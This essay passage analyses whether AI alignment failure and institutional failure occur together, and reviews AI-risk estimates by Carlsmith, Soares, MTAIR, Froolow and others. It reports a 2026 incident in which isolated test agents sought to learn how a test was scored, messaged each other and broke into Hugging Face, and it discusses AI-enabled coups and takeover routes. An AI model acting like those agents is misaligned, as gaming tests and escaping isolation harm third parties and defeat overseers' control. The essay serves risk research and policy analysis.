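Institutions may also come under more strain when alignment goes well. Cappelen and colleagues argue that researchers will keep making AI systems more powerful after they are safe, as long as nothing goes wrong. RLHF has already had a similar effect. Dung and Mai note that models without it often behave erratically and follow instructions poorly, so a technique meant to make models safer also made them easier to use and sell. This brings more investment and faster progress, which leave institutions less time to adapt.

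An AI system that reliably does what its operators want could also help them seize power. Wilkinson and colleagues list AI-enabled coups among possible crises and describe a combination of mass propaganda, fake videos of national leaders and cyberattacks on the state. A plotter would have good reason to distrust an unreliable system, so better alignment might remove an obstacle to a coup, unless developers had also trained the system to refuse to help.

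Both effects make institutional failure more likely when alignment succeeds, which lowers the correlation between the two failures without making anyone safer. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, though the history of RLHF provides some evidence for the first.

### Government action in June 2026

The fastest government response of 2026 came before the break-in at Hugging Face. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

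The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that, according to Anthropic, officials were concerned about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards against misuse. The order therefore responded to what people might do with the models, not to a system pursuing its own goals. It didn't last long. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

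The episode had some lasting influence on how companies release models. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) thought the "chaotic" action against Anthropic might preview how the administration would apply a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. In early August, the administration reportedly finished a framework for developers of the most advanced models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only."

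An administration that had opposed most AI regulation could act very quickly when it saw a threat to national security and already had a suitable legal power. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' point about existing laws and suggests that governments don't always need a disaster before they act. But the June restrictions concerned who could use a model outside the company, and the July failure happened during a company's own testing.

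### The July break-in and what followed

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned them started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that these agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They were worried about a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented.

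By Cappelen and colleagues' criteria, this incident was a mediocre warning. AI agents clearly caused it, but the damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. People could also easily see the incident as a problem of poor isolation, which a developer can fix. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI responded with more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

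Several outside groups wanted more than repairs by the company. METR called for independent investigations into what drives such misbehavior and how training produces it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that voluntary reporting had not been enough and that governments should require companies to report incidents.

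METR's own investigation illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI was forthcoming, by METR's account. It gave three investigators six days on its premises and more than a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI chose to invite them, and it could redact non-public information from their report. METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

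State governments could demand information without waiting for an invitation. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, describes a joint request that followed the break-in. California announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI, and sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general considered the attack "entirely foreseeable".

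The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the investigation has already revealed more incidents than OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July.

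California is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any related profits, and it seeks $2,500 per violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing credits METR estimates it used for its investigation. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

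Cappelen and colleagues advise people who want accidents to lead to a ban to hold the whole industry responsible, not just a few bad actors. California has taken legal action against only one company, OpenAI, which insists that the problem is industry-wide. A ruling against OpenAI might still make other developers more careful, since the same laws apply to anyone doing business in the state.

The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that governments and companies signed on November 9, has a less certain connection to the break-in. The published text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, though Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during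 training and internal use, which would cover a test like the one in July. But the text refers to earlier summits and a UN Security Council meeting in September and doesn't mention the break-in, so the signers might have agreed to much the same thing if the break-in hadn't happened.

The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc notes. On incidents, the signers "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements". By contrast, in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, countries adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Chernobyl was far worse than the break-in, so Cappelen and colleagues would expect it to produce the stronger response. Small AI failures can evidently lead to investigations and lawsuits, but there is little sign yet that they lead to binding rules.

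### Putting dates on the loop

If weak institutions cause misalignment, and misalignment then changes institutions, the arrows form a loop. Dated variables remove it, as they did for weak rules and racing. For example:

isolation of tests in early July 2026 → break-in in mid-July → lawsuit in November → isolation of tests in 2027

Tests appear at both ends, but they are separate variables, because nothing that happens in 2027 can affect a test in 2026. The last arrow shows a possible effect, not a prediction. The dates must also be close enough together that no effect can travel all the way around the loop between one date and the next. One variable per year may be enough for legislation, but not for the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

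The correlation between failures can even change sign depending on which came first. Suppose that regulators start each year either weak or strong, and that a serious AI incident happens during the year with probability 0.4 if they are weak and 0.2 if they are strong. An incident makes weak regulators strong half the time. A year without an incident makes strong regulators complacent, and therefore weak, a quarter of the time. Otherwise, regulators stay as they were.

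In the long run, regulators are weak at the start of half of all years. Incidents are twice as common in those years as in the others, so weak regulation at the start of a year is positively correlated with an incident during it. But regulators are weak after only 33% of years with an incident, compared with 57% of years without one, so weak regulation after a year is negatively correlated with an incident during it. An analyst who ignored whether regulators were weak before or after an incident could find either correlation in the same history.

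Dates also blur the line between direct and common causes. A regulator that is weak in 2026 may let a company build a misaligned system in 2027, and it may still be weak when that system starts to cause harm:

alignment failure in 2027 ← weak institutions in 2026 → institutional failure in 2027

Viewed over a decade, this looks like a direct effect of institutions on alignment, but the earlier institutional weakness is a common cause of both failures when the same period is viewed year by year.

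## How do published estimates of AI catastrophe treat the link?

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of several steps. Few include a separate term for institutions, and fewer show what would make alignment and institutions fail together. These omissions limit what readers can learn about policy from the estimates, but they don't make the estimates wrong, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the right result whatever the causal structure.

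### Why a conditional chain is valid

For alignment failure A and institutional failure I,

P(A and I) = P(A) × P(I | A).

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether A causes I, I causes A, or something else causes both. That is why 0.5 × 0.68 gave 0.34 in graphs G1, G2 and G3. The steps don't have to follow the order of causes, since P(I) × P(A | I) gives the same answer. Longer chains work the same way, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps.

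Forecasters can still give poor conditional probabilities. Someone who tries to estimate P(I | A) may estimate P(I) instead, because it is hard to imagine everything else that would probably be true in a world where alignment had failed.

A different mistake is to read P(I | A) as the effect of A on I. In G1, for example, alignment failure is evidence of a fast pace, but a technique that prevented the failure would not give legislators more time.

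### Where institutions enter Carlsmith's estimate

Much later work builds on Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. It concerns "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what they could do with power. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones:

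| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
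| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He treated these numbers as rough. Low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%.

Institutions affect at least three of the premises, though none is specifically about them. Premise 3 depends partly on whether regulation, liability and public anger make risky systems unattractive to use, so it reflects more than the difficulty of alignment. For premise 4, Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any damage on that scale, so the premise requires people to have responded badly to them. Premise 5 depends on whether the world can still correct the problem.

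The last three premises together have a probability of 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. Carlsmith therefore expects humanity to avoid catastrophe in three out of four cases where alignment is hard in his sense. Some of those cases are due to competent institutions and others to the limits of the AI systems, but his estimates don't separate the two.

Participants in a 2023 workshop on the argument found a related difficulty. Premise 3 allows for careful developers with aligned systems alongside reckless competitors with misaligned ones. To estimate premise 4, a forecaster has to average over very different worlds, each of which would present institutions with a different task. In some, aligned AI helps with defense, or warning shots have already produced a strong response. In others, a system improves too fast for anyone to react, or progress is slow but every system is misaligned.

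Carlsmith himself warns that people may find it hard to take the earlier premises fully into account, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak. Premise 4 has a probability of 0.4 if they are strong and 0.9 if they are weak. Once premise 4 is true, premise 5 has a probability of 0.1 if they are strong and 0.7 if they are weak. The simple averages are 0.65 and 0.40, the same as in the table, and multiplying them gives 0.26. But the correct probability of both is

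0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.335.

A trillion dollars of damage is evidence that institutions are weak, so the correct conditional probability for premise 5 is 0.52 (0.335 divided by 0.65). This correction raises the overall estimate from 5.1% to 6.6%. Carlsmith may already have allowed for this, since he writes that after so much damage "things are looking dire".

Reading a conditional probability as an effect is a more serious mistake in this example. Suppose a government passes a rule that strong institutions enforce perfectly and weak ones ignore. The probability of premise 4 falls to 0 where institutions are strong and stays at 0.9 where they are weak, for an average of 0.45. An analyst who left premise 5 at 0.52 would expect the overall risk to fall by almost a third, from 6.6% to 4.6%. It would actually fall only to 6.2%, because every remaining case of large damage involves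 weak institutions, which raises the probability of premise 5 to 0.7. The chain is still valid after the policy, but the analyst has to re-estimate its later steps, which requires a causal model.

Carlsmith avoids this mistake by leaving interventions out of his analysis. He describes a rate effect, in which rapid progress would cause general upheaval and leave less time to gain experience with failures and correct them. He also describes an effect of misalignment on institutions, listing weakening human institutions among the ways a misaligned system might gain power, for instance by spreading mistrust or compromising governments and the police. He doesn't give either effect its own probability.

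### Soares and the value of more time

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a shorter version of the argument with three premises. He gave a probability of 85% that APS systems become feasible by 2070, 95% that aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, and 95% that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 77%.

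Timelines explain very little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. If Carlsmith had assigned 85% instead of 65% to his first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, his result would have been only 6.7%. Given that premise, his estimates imply an 8% chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 90%. They disagree almost entirely about what happens afterward, which depends on both alignment and institutions.

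The three-premise version makes it even harder to see whether direct or common causes matter. In 2022 Soares blamed humanity's general incompetence for the correlation between its failures, but the chain has no term for incompetence, so any effect it has would have to be included in the two 95% figures. In published replies to comments, Carlsmith also raises the possibility that alignment is easy and people "mess up anyway". Neither chain counts such cases, because each requires alignment to be hard.

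Soares wrote that most of his hope for survival came from having more time than he expected. In his estimate, 15 of the 23 percentage points of survival come from the possibility that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. When Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived after 2070, Soares said he would give much better odds.

Soares's answer is a conditional probability, not an estimate of what a delay would achieve. If AGI arrived late, that would be evidence about other things, such as how hard it was to build or how well governments had restrained developers. A deliberate delay would provide more time but not necessarily those other conditions, so his answer supports delay only to the extent that he thinks time itself helps.

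### A causal diagram, and a model that left it behind

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project came closest to showing why the failures might occur together. Starting in 2021, its members published a large influence diagram whose arrows connect the main questions in debates about AI risk.

In one part of the diagram, a catastrophe happens if a misaligned project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. Governing systems can prevent a project from gaining that advantage. The category includes governments, laws and norms, and even other AI systems. Takeoff speed affects both sides. Fast progress leaves less time to notice and correct a misbehaving system, and it lets the leading project pull further ahead of its rivals. In simplified form,

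misaligned AI ← fast takeoff → one project gains a decisive advantage.

This is a common cause, though the event on the right is not quite institutional failure. Fast takeoff gives institutions a more powerful opponent, which they might fail to stop even if they worked as well as before.

The diagram also includes some level effects. AI systems could gain influence by manipulating people, and a society that came to depend on AI could no longer simply switch it off. Some of the catastrophes in the diagram don't require misalignment. People might use obedient systems to do great harm, or competition between groups might destroy most of what they value.

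MTAIR's members called their model preliminary. It treated many outcomes as all or nothing, and it left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds with both aligned and misaligned systems. They had only tentative plans for collecting the expert judgments the model needed, so it offered a causal structure but no finished estimate.

A 2023 model from the same project is an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in a program called Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises and compare them with those of expert reviewers, whose median estimate of catastrophe was 9.15%. They can also give weight to "outside view" arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. But the central calculation only multiplies the six probabilities, so takeoff speed and governing systems no longer connect parts of the model as they did in the earlier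 diagram. A user who wants to know what slower progress would do has to guess new values for every premise it might affect.

The model can also represent uncertainty about each premise by drawing values from a range. The builders treated these draws as independent, although they thought the true covariances were probably not zero. If forecasters who expect alignment to be hard also expect a poor response to it, the average risk is higher than the model's estimate, just as the pessimist and the optimist in the earlier example averaged 34% instead of 25%.

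### Two models by Froolow

The pseudonymous analyst Froolow reached a much lower figure in 2022. Froolow surveyed people interested in AI risk and combined their answers into many "synthetic" forecasts, each with its own probability of catastrophe. The typical forecast, measured by the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%, while the ordinary average was 9.65%.

A commenter objected that the ordinary average is the right guide to a bet or a decision, which seems correct. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. Froolow considered the spread more important than either average. The model gave a 33% chance that the risk was below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it was above 35%.

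Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on why nobody has found alien civilizations. That paper asked how likely it is that our galaxy contains no others, and greater uncertainty about each factor changes the answer. For AI risk, the question is about the average, which extra uncertainty hardly changes. The Analytica model's builders showed this with Carlsmith's numbers. As they added uncertainty, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the average barely changed. They also noted that the median would move in the opposite direction if the same argument were written as a list of things that must go right for humanity to survive. Neither change in the median is evidence about how the steps are connected.

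In 2023 Froolow argued that analysts had spent too much effort refining the numbers in such models and too little questioning their structure. The second model replaced the chain with three possible outcomes: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and an unrelated catastrophe. Each takes an uncertain amount of time to occur, and whichever comes first determines the future. Thousands of simulations gave a 6.7% risk from out-of-control AI, compared with 9.8% when timing played no part.

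The survey answers explain most of the difference. The median respondent expected that a catastrophe, if one happened, would come between 2054 and 2057, and that alignment would be solved in 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, the solution always comes a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and a model that treats the dates as uncertain can include that possibility.

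Some of the reduction would not make people safer, because that probability moved to unrelated catastrophes that happen before AI can cause one, such as nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government. In Froolow's model, a terrible institutional failure can therefore prevent an AI catastrophe by happening first, the reverse of the usual link. The effect is small because Froolow gave totalitarianism a very low probability.

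This model can be used to estimate the effect of delaying advanced AI, which a chain can't. When Froolow moved the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved. This is an intervention, because Froolow set the date and worked out the consequences. The estimate assumes that the delay would not slow alignment research. The true benefit would be smaller if researchers need advanced systems to study.

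In the model, time affects alignment but not institutions, which are absent, so only half of a common cause is represented. Froolow acknowledged not knowing whether governments would spend more or less on alignment as the danger grew. In a side experiment, researchers could also invent a reliable test for misalignment, assuming that governments would then ban unsafe systems before those systems gained power. This reduced the risk substantially. Froolow left the experiment out of the main results for lack of confidence in the details, although it came closer to modeling institutions than any other part of the work.

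### Layers of safety that share a weakness

Cappelen and colleagues begin with survival instead of disaster. They tell four "survival stories". AI may turn out to be too hard to develop much further, humanity may ban it, powerful systems may have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people may detect and disable the systems that do. The stories act as four layers of safety, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

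P(doom) = P(no technical barrier) × P(no ban | no barrier) × P(no alignment | no barrier or ban) × P(no oversight | none of the others).

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%. It is 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to justify an estimate below about 5%. For an estimate of 5% or lower, someone who gives the first two layers together an 80% chance of working must give the last two together at least a 75% chance.

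Unlike Carlsmith, "AI Survival Stories" gives institutions a separate step, a ban on AI research. Oversight is also partly institutional, because it relies on regulations and human monitors. The paper describes the challenges facing its four survival stories as "structurally independent", but later says that some overlap. Both alignment and oversight become harder if AI systems come into conflict with people. Both also need to be almost perfectly reliable, because even small risks accumulate over the thousands of years the paper considers.

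Different kinds of challenges can have the same cause. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban is difficult because AI development is a race. They also worry that developers will be tempted to give up a little control over their systems in return for a lot more power. These are obstacles to separate layers, but a race would strengthen both. The paper mentions direct causation as well. As AI becomes more powerful, people will build it into their economies and daily lives, which will make it harder to ban. More powerful AI could instead make a ban easier, if AI systems persuaded humanity to stop developing them. The formula has no variable for any of these causes.

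The formula is still valid, because it uses conditional probabilities. The harder question is whether 50% is a reasonable figure for each of them. Grossi argues that it isn't, even for someone with no opinion about any of the layers. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be with other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose that half of oversight's 50% chance comes from methods that need aligned AI. Those methods are useless once alignment has failed, so oversight then works only 25% of the time, and

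P(doom) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but a rise from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase. He then counts a ban as another method of oversight. If the three kinds of method are equally likely, only a third of the original 50% chance that oversight succeeds remains after both alignment and a ban have failed. Oversight then fails with probability 0.833, and the risk rises to 10.416%.

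The correction is in the right direction, but its exact figures are poorly supported. Grossi assumes that aligned AI would guarantee successful oversight, so if alignment has a 50% chance, oversight by aligned AI must have at least a 50% chance too. His calculation gives it only 25%. The adjusted risk makes more sense as a separate judgment that oversight without aligned AI works about a quarter of the time. Grossi also admits that it is controversial to start by treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing favors one over another.

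He contrasts the four AI layers with defenses against Covid, where he thinks closed borders, household rules and handwashing worked independently. Even that is doubtful, because a frightened public is more likely both to wash its hands and to support closing the borders.

A race could produce a similar number for a completely different reason. Suppose that a race is as likely as not, and that a ban, alignment and oversight each fail with probability 0.75 if there is one and 0.25 if there isn't. Each still fails half the time overall, but the probability of doom is

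0.5 × (0.5 × 0.75³ + 0.5 × 0.25³) = 10.9%.

In this case, preventing the race would reduce the risk to 0.8%. In Grossi's version there is no race, and the link exists because overseers lose a tool when alignment fails. Two analysts could therefore agree on a risk of 10% or 11% but disagree about whether preventing a race would reduce it.

Grossi also points out that the estimate depends on how many layers the analyst thinks of. Adding one unknown survival story with a 50% chance halves the original risk to 3.125%, and adding four reduces it to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many such stories exist, or whether the unknown layers would fail together with the known ones. Carlsmith similarly worried that each extra premise in his argument tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities.

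Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that people choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom given that strategy, instead of the overall probability. This is a step toward policy analysis, but an ordinary conditional probability can still mislead. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or only mildly dangerous, and that a ban halves the risk either way, from 40% to 20% or from 5% to 2.5%. Governments adopt a ban in 80% of the very dangerous worlds, where accidents have frightened them, but in only 10% of the mild ones. Then

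P(doom | ban) = 18% and P(doom | no ban) = 11%,

which makes the ban look harmful. The comparison that matters is

P(doom | do(ban)) = 11% and P(doom | do(no ban)) = 22.5%.

### Recent work on better models

Valentin Meyer's AMTAIR, a 2025 project to automate the modeling that MTAIR did by hand, uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. One of its test cases was Carlsmith's argument. An analyst can set a variable in such a network to represent a policy and recalculate the risk. However, the result depends on the network's arrows, which the software has to get from the text. If an author says only that two failures tend to occur together, the text gives no good basis for drawing an arrow between them in either direction or for adding a common cause.

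Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which they consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But modeling the dependence requires an estimate for each pair of parameters, and n parameters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Carlsmith's six premises form 15 pairs, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Estimating the dependence for every pair could add more uncertainty than it removes.

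If most of the dependence among six premises comes from one common cause, competitive pressure, a modeler can draw six arrows from that variable instead of estimating 15 correlations. The arrows also show what would change if the pressure eased, which the correlations don't. This works less well if the premises share many causes or affect one another directly.

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models for different purposes. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a danger threshold can use a model that is accurate near the threshold, but finding out which safeguards work best requires a model that represents the causal pathways. Most existing models describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

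Jackson and colleagues add that models can be useful even when their estimates differ, as long as they rank the possible interventions in the same order. G1, G2 and G3 had identical estimates but different rankings, so agreement about the size of a risk is weak evidence of agreement about how to reduce it. They also favor averaging the results of different models, which can reduce the influence of any one bad assumption but can't account for a cause that every model leaves out.

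### How often do estimates conflate the two explanations?

An analyst would conflate the two explanations by treating the effect of a common cause as if AI capabilities had weakened institutions, or the other way around. For example, a race might cause both misalignment and weak regulation, and someone who sees them occur together might wrongly conclude that better AI is making regulators worse. An analyst who gives only the probability that alignment and institutions both fail makes a different mistake by leaving out both explanations.

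The table compares the eight estimates and models discussed here. It omits AMTAIR and the workshop paper because neither contains its own account of how AI might cause a catastrophe. "In prose" marks a cause described in the text but left out of the calculation.

| Estimate or model | Separate institutional term? | May it depend on alignment? | Pace or racing as an upstream variable? | Arrow from capability to institutions? | Can it give the effect of a policy? |
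|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | No | Only inside later premises | In prose | In prose, for misaligned systems | No |
| Soares | No | Only inside the last premise | In prose | No | No |
| MTAIR diagram | Yes, governing systems | Yes, through takeoff speed | Yes, takeoff speed | In part | In principle, with numbers added |
| 2023 Analytica model | No | Only inside later premises | No | No | No |
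| Froolow, 2022 | No | Only inside later premises | No | No | No |
| Froolow, 2023 | No | Only inside later steps | Yes, but it affects only alignment | No | Only for a delay |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Yes, a ban | Yes | In prose | In prose | No |
| Grossi | Yes, a ban | Yes | No | No | No |

Seven of the eight estimates leave both direct and common causes out of the calculation. The eighth, the MTAIR diagram, includes a common cause and part of the direct route. None of the eight conflates the two explanations in the strict sense. Three have a separate institutional term. Only Froolow's second model puts a number on the effect of a policy, and it does not include institutions.

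Confusion is more likely when a reader uses one of these estimates to choose a policy. For example, a reader who treats Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 as fixed could overestimate the benefit of a rule that only strong institutions would enforce.

This count covers eight works, which are neither a survey of the literature nor independent of each other. Soares, the Analytica model and both of Froolow's models adopted some version of Carlsmith's premises, so those four lack an institutional term largely because Carlsmith left it out.

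## How could one tell which explanation is right?

The correlation between alignment failure and institutional failure may exist only in forecasters' answers. In that case, no fact about AI or institutions would explain it, so this possibility is worth checking first.

### Do forecasters' answers move together?

Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own probabilities for the six premises of his argument. One analyst later calculated the correlation between the reviewers' probabilities for each pair of premises, and 13 of the 15 correlations were positive. If an independent coin toss had decided the sign of each correlation, the chance of two or fewer negative ones would have been 0.4%.

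The analyst told readers to put almost no trust in this calculation. The 15 correlations are not independent, since each premise appears in five of them. The analyst also left out one reviewer and had to invent some answers for Soares, who had used three premises instead of six. Splitting his two 95% figures among the premises they covered gave him five answers of 97% or 98%. In a small group, one person with such high answers can make many of the correlations positive. The analyst also wondered whether the result would have gone into the essay if it had been the opposite.

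The essay was about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the claim that people who multiply the probabilities of successive steps get answers that are too low. The usual explanation is that a chain of steps counts only one route to the outcome. The analyst thinks this matters little for Carlsmith's argument, because most routes to an AI takeover pass through his premises. The analyst instead blames poor conditioning. Someone who considers the first three premises unlikely, but must assume all three before estimating the fourth, should imagine having been wrong three times. Being wrong that often is a reason to doubt the outlook behind all the answers, as well as the three answers. Similarly, a trader who has lost money on three companies in three days should hesitate over the fourth, even without knowing what went wrong.

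In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can also mislead by hiding how many things must be true at once. Both problems are real, so it makes sense to estimate the risk with the claim whole and with it split into parts, then investigate any large difference between the two estimates.

But even a perfect set of positive correlations among reviewers would not show that the two failures go together. That depends on correlation across futures, which is part of what a single forecaster believes and can't be inferred from comparing forecasters with one another. The answers of the pessimist and the optimist described earlier were correlated across people, though neither believed the failures were linked. Conversely, ten forecasters who all accept graph G1 would give identical answers, and so show no correlation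 across people, even though each believes in a strong link.

A survey could distinguish the two explanations by asking each forecaster for P(I | A) and P(I | not A). A forecaster who gives the same answer to both sees no link, while one who accepts G1, G2 or G3 would answer 0.68 and 0.32. The survey could then ask both questions again, telling forecasters to assume that AI development is fast. A forecaster who accepts G1 would now answer 0.8 to both, because in G1 the pace of development explains the whole link, while one who accepts G2 or G3 would still answer 0.68 and 0.32. The survey would show which explanation forecasters accept, but not whether it is right.

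### Pessimism about alignment without pessimism about the outcome

If general pessimism explained people's answers, those who were gloomier than Carlsmith about alignment should also have been gloomier about what would follow. The forecasting company Good Judgment put his premises to a group of superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on earlier questions. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their medians from May 2023 with his original estimates:

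| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced planning systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures occur | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

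The superforecasters' answers to the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But their answers to premises 4 and 5 multiply to just over 1%, compared with his 26%. They were more worried than he was about building misaligned systems and much less worried about the consequences. A single pessimism factor can't produce that pattern. (Carlsmith considers premise 6 substantially a question of ethics, so it is less relevant here.)

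However, this compares one person with the median of a group, so it doesn't show how individual members' answers were related. The superforecasters who worried most about alignment may also have worried most about the other premises. Low probabilities for premises 4 and 5 also may not reflect faith in institutions, because a forecaster could expect AI systems to be too weak to take over.

The exercise also provides some evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters gave all six premises together a probability of 1%, but their medians for the six premises multiply to only about 0.2%. This gap may reflect the fallacy, but medians can produce such a gap even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three forecasters consider a two-step chain. One gives the steps 90% and 40%, another 40% and 90%, and the third 40% and 40%. The median for each step is 40%, and these medians multiply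 to 16%. But the forecasters' totals for the whole chain are 36%, 36% and 16%, so the median total is 36%.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. The forecasts are more than three years old. They predate the break-in at Hugging Face and most other evidence about AI agents, so they are more useful for studying how people's beliefs fit together than for judging the size of the risk.

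Another survey found stronger signs of a general outlook. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and found two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

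Field connects the disagreement to what people have read. Of the experts, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because reading about safety makes people worry, or because people who already worry read more about it.

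The clusters mostly concern technical beliefs. None of Field's nine statements was about whether governments or courts would cope, so the survey can't show whether people who expect alignment to fail also expect institutions to fail. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship program. The diagram of the clusters includes only the statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the two camps look more distinct.

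Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and repeated the questions afterward. The same design could test whether a general outlook affects people's answers. Researchers could show half the participants evidence that governments had handled an unrelated emergency badly, then ask everyone how hard it is to align AI. If those who saw the evidence rated alignment as harder, researchers would have to ask them whether they were reacting to a gloomy story or believed, like Soares, that the same incompetence spoils both efforts.

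### What the three graphs predict

A link in people's beliefs might still correspond to a link in the world. Researchers can look for one in smaller failures, such as a model that deceives its testers or an agency that overlooks a dangerous product. If these resemble the large failures, the three graphs predict different patterns:

| Question | G1: fast pace causes both | G2: high capability causes both | G3: misalignment damages institutions |
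|---|---|---|---|
| Do the failures still go together among cases with the same pace? | No | Yes, unless capability is also the same | Yes |
| Do institutions with more exposure to AI decline more? | No | Yes | Only if the AI systems are misaligned |
| Does the harm fade if progress stops for years? | Yes | No | Not while misaligned systems remain in use |

### Holding the pace fixed

To answer the first question in the table, an analyst could compare AI models that developers had trained and tested on similar schedules. If misbehavior and lapses in oversight were no longer correlated among these models, rushed schedules would probably explain the link. Economists have tried the same approach on corporate defaults, with much better data, and still disagree about the answer.

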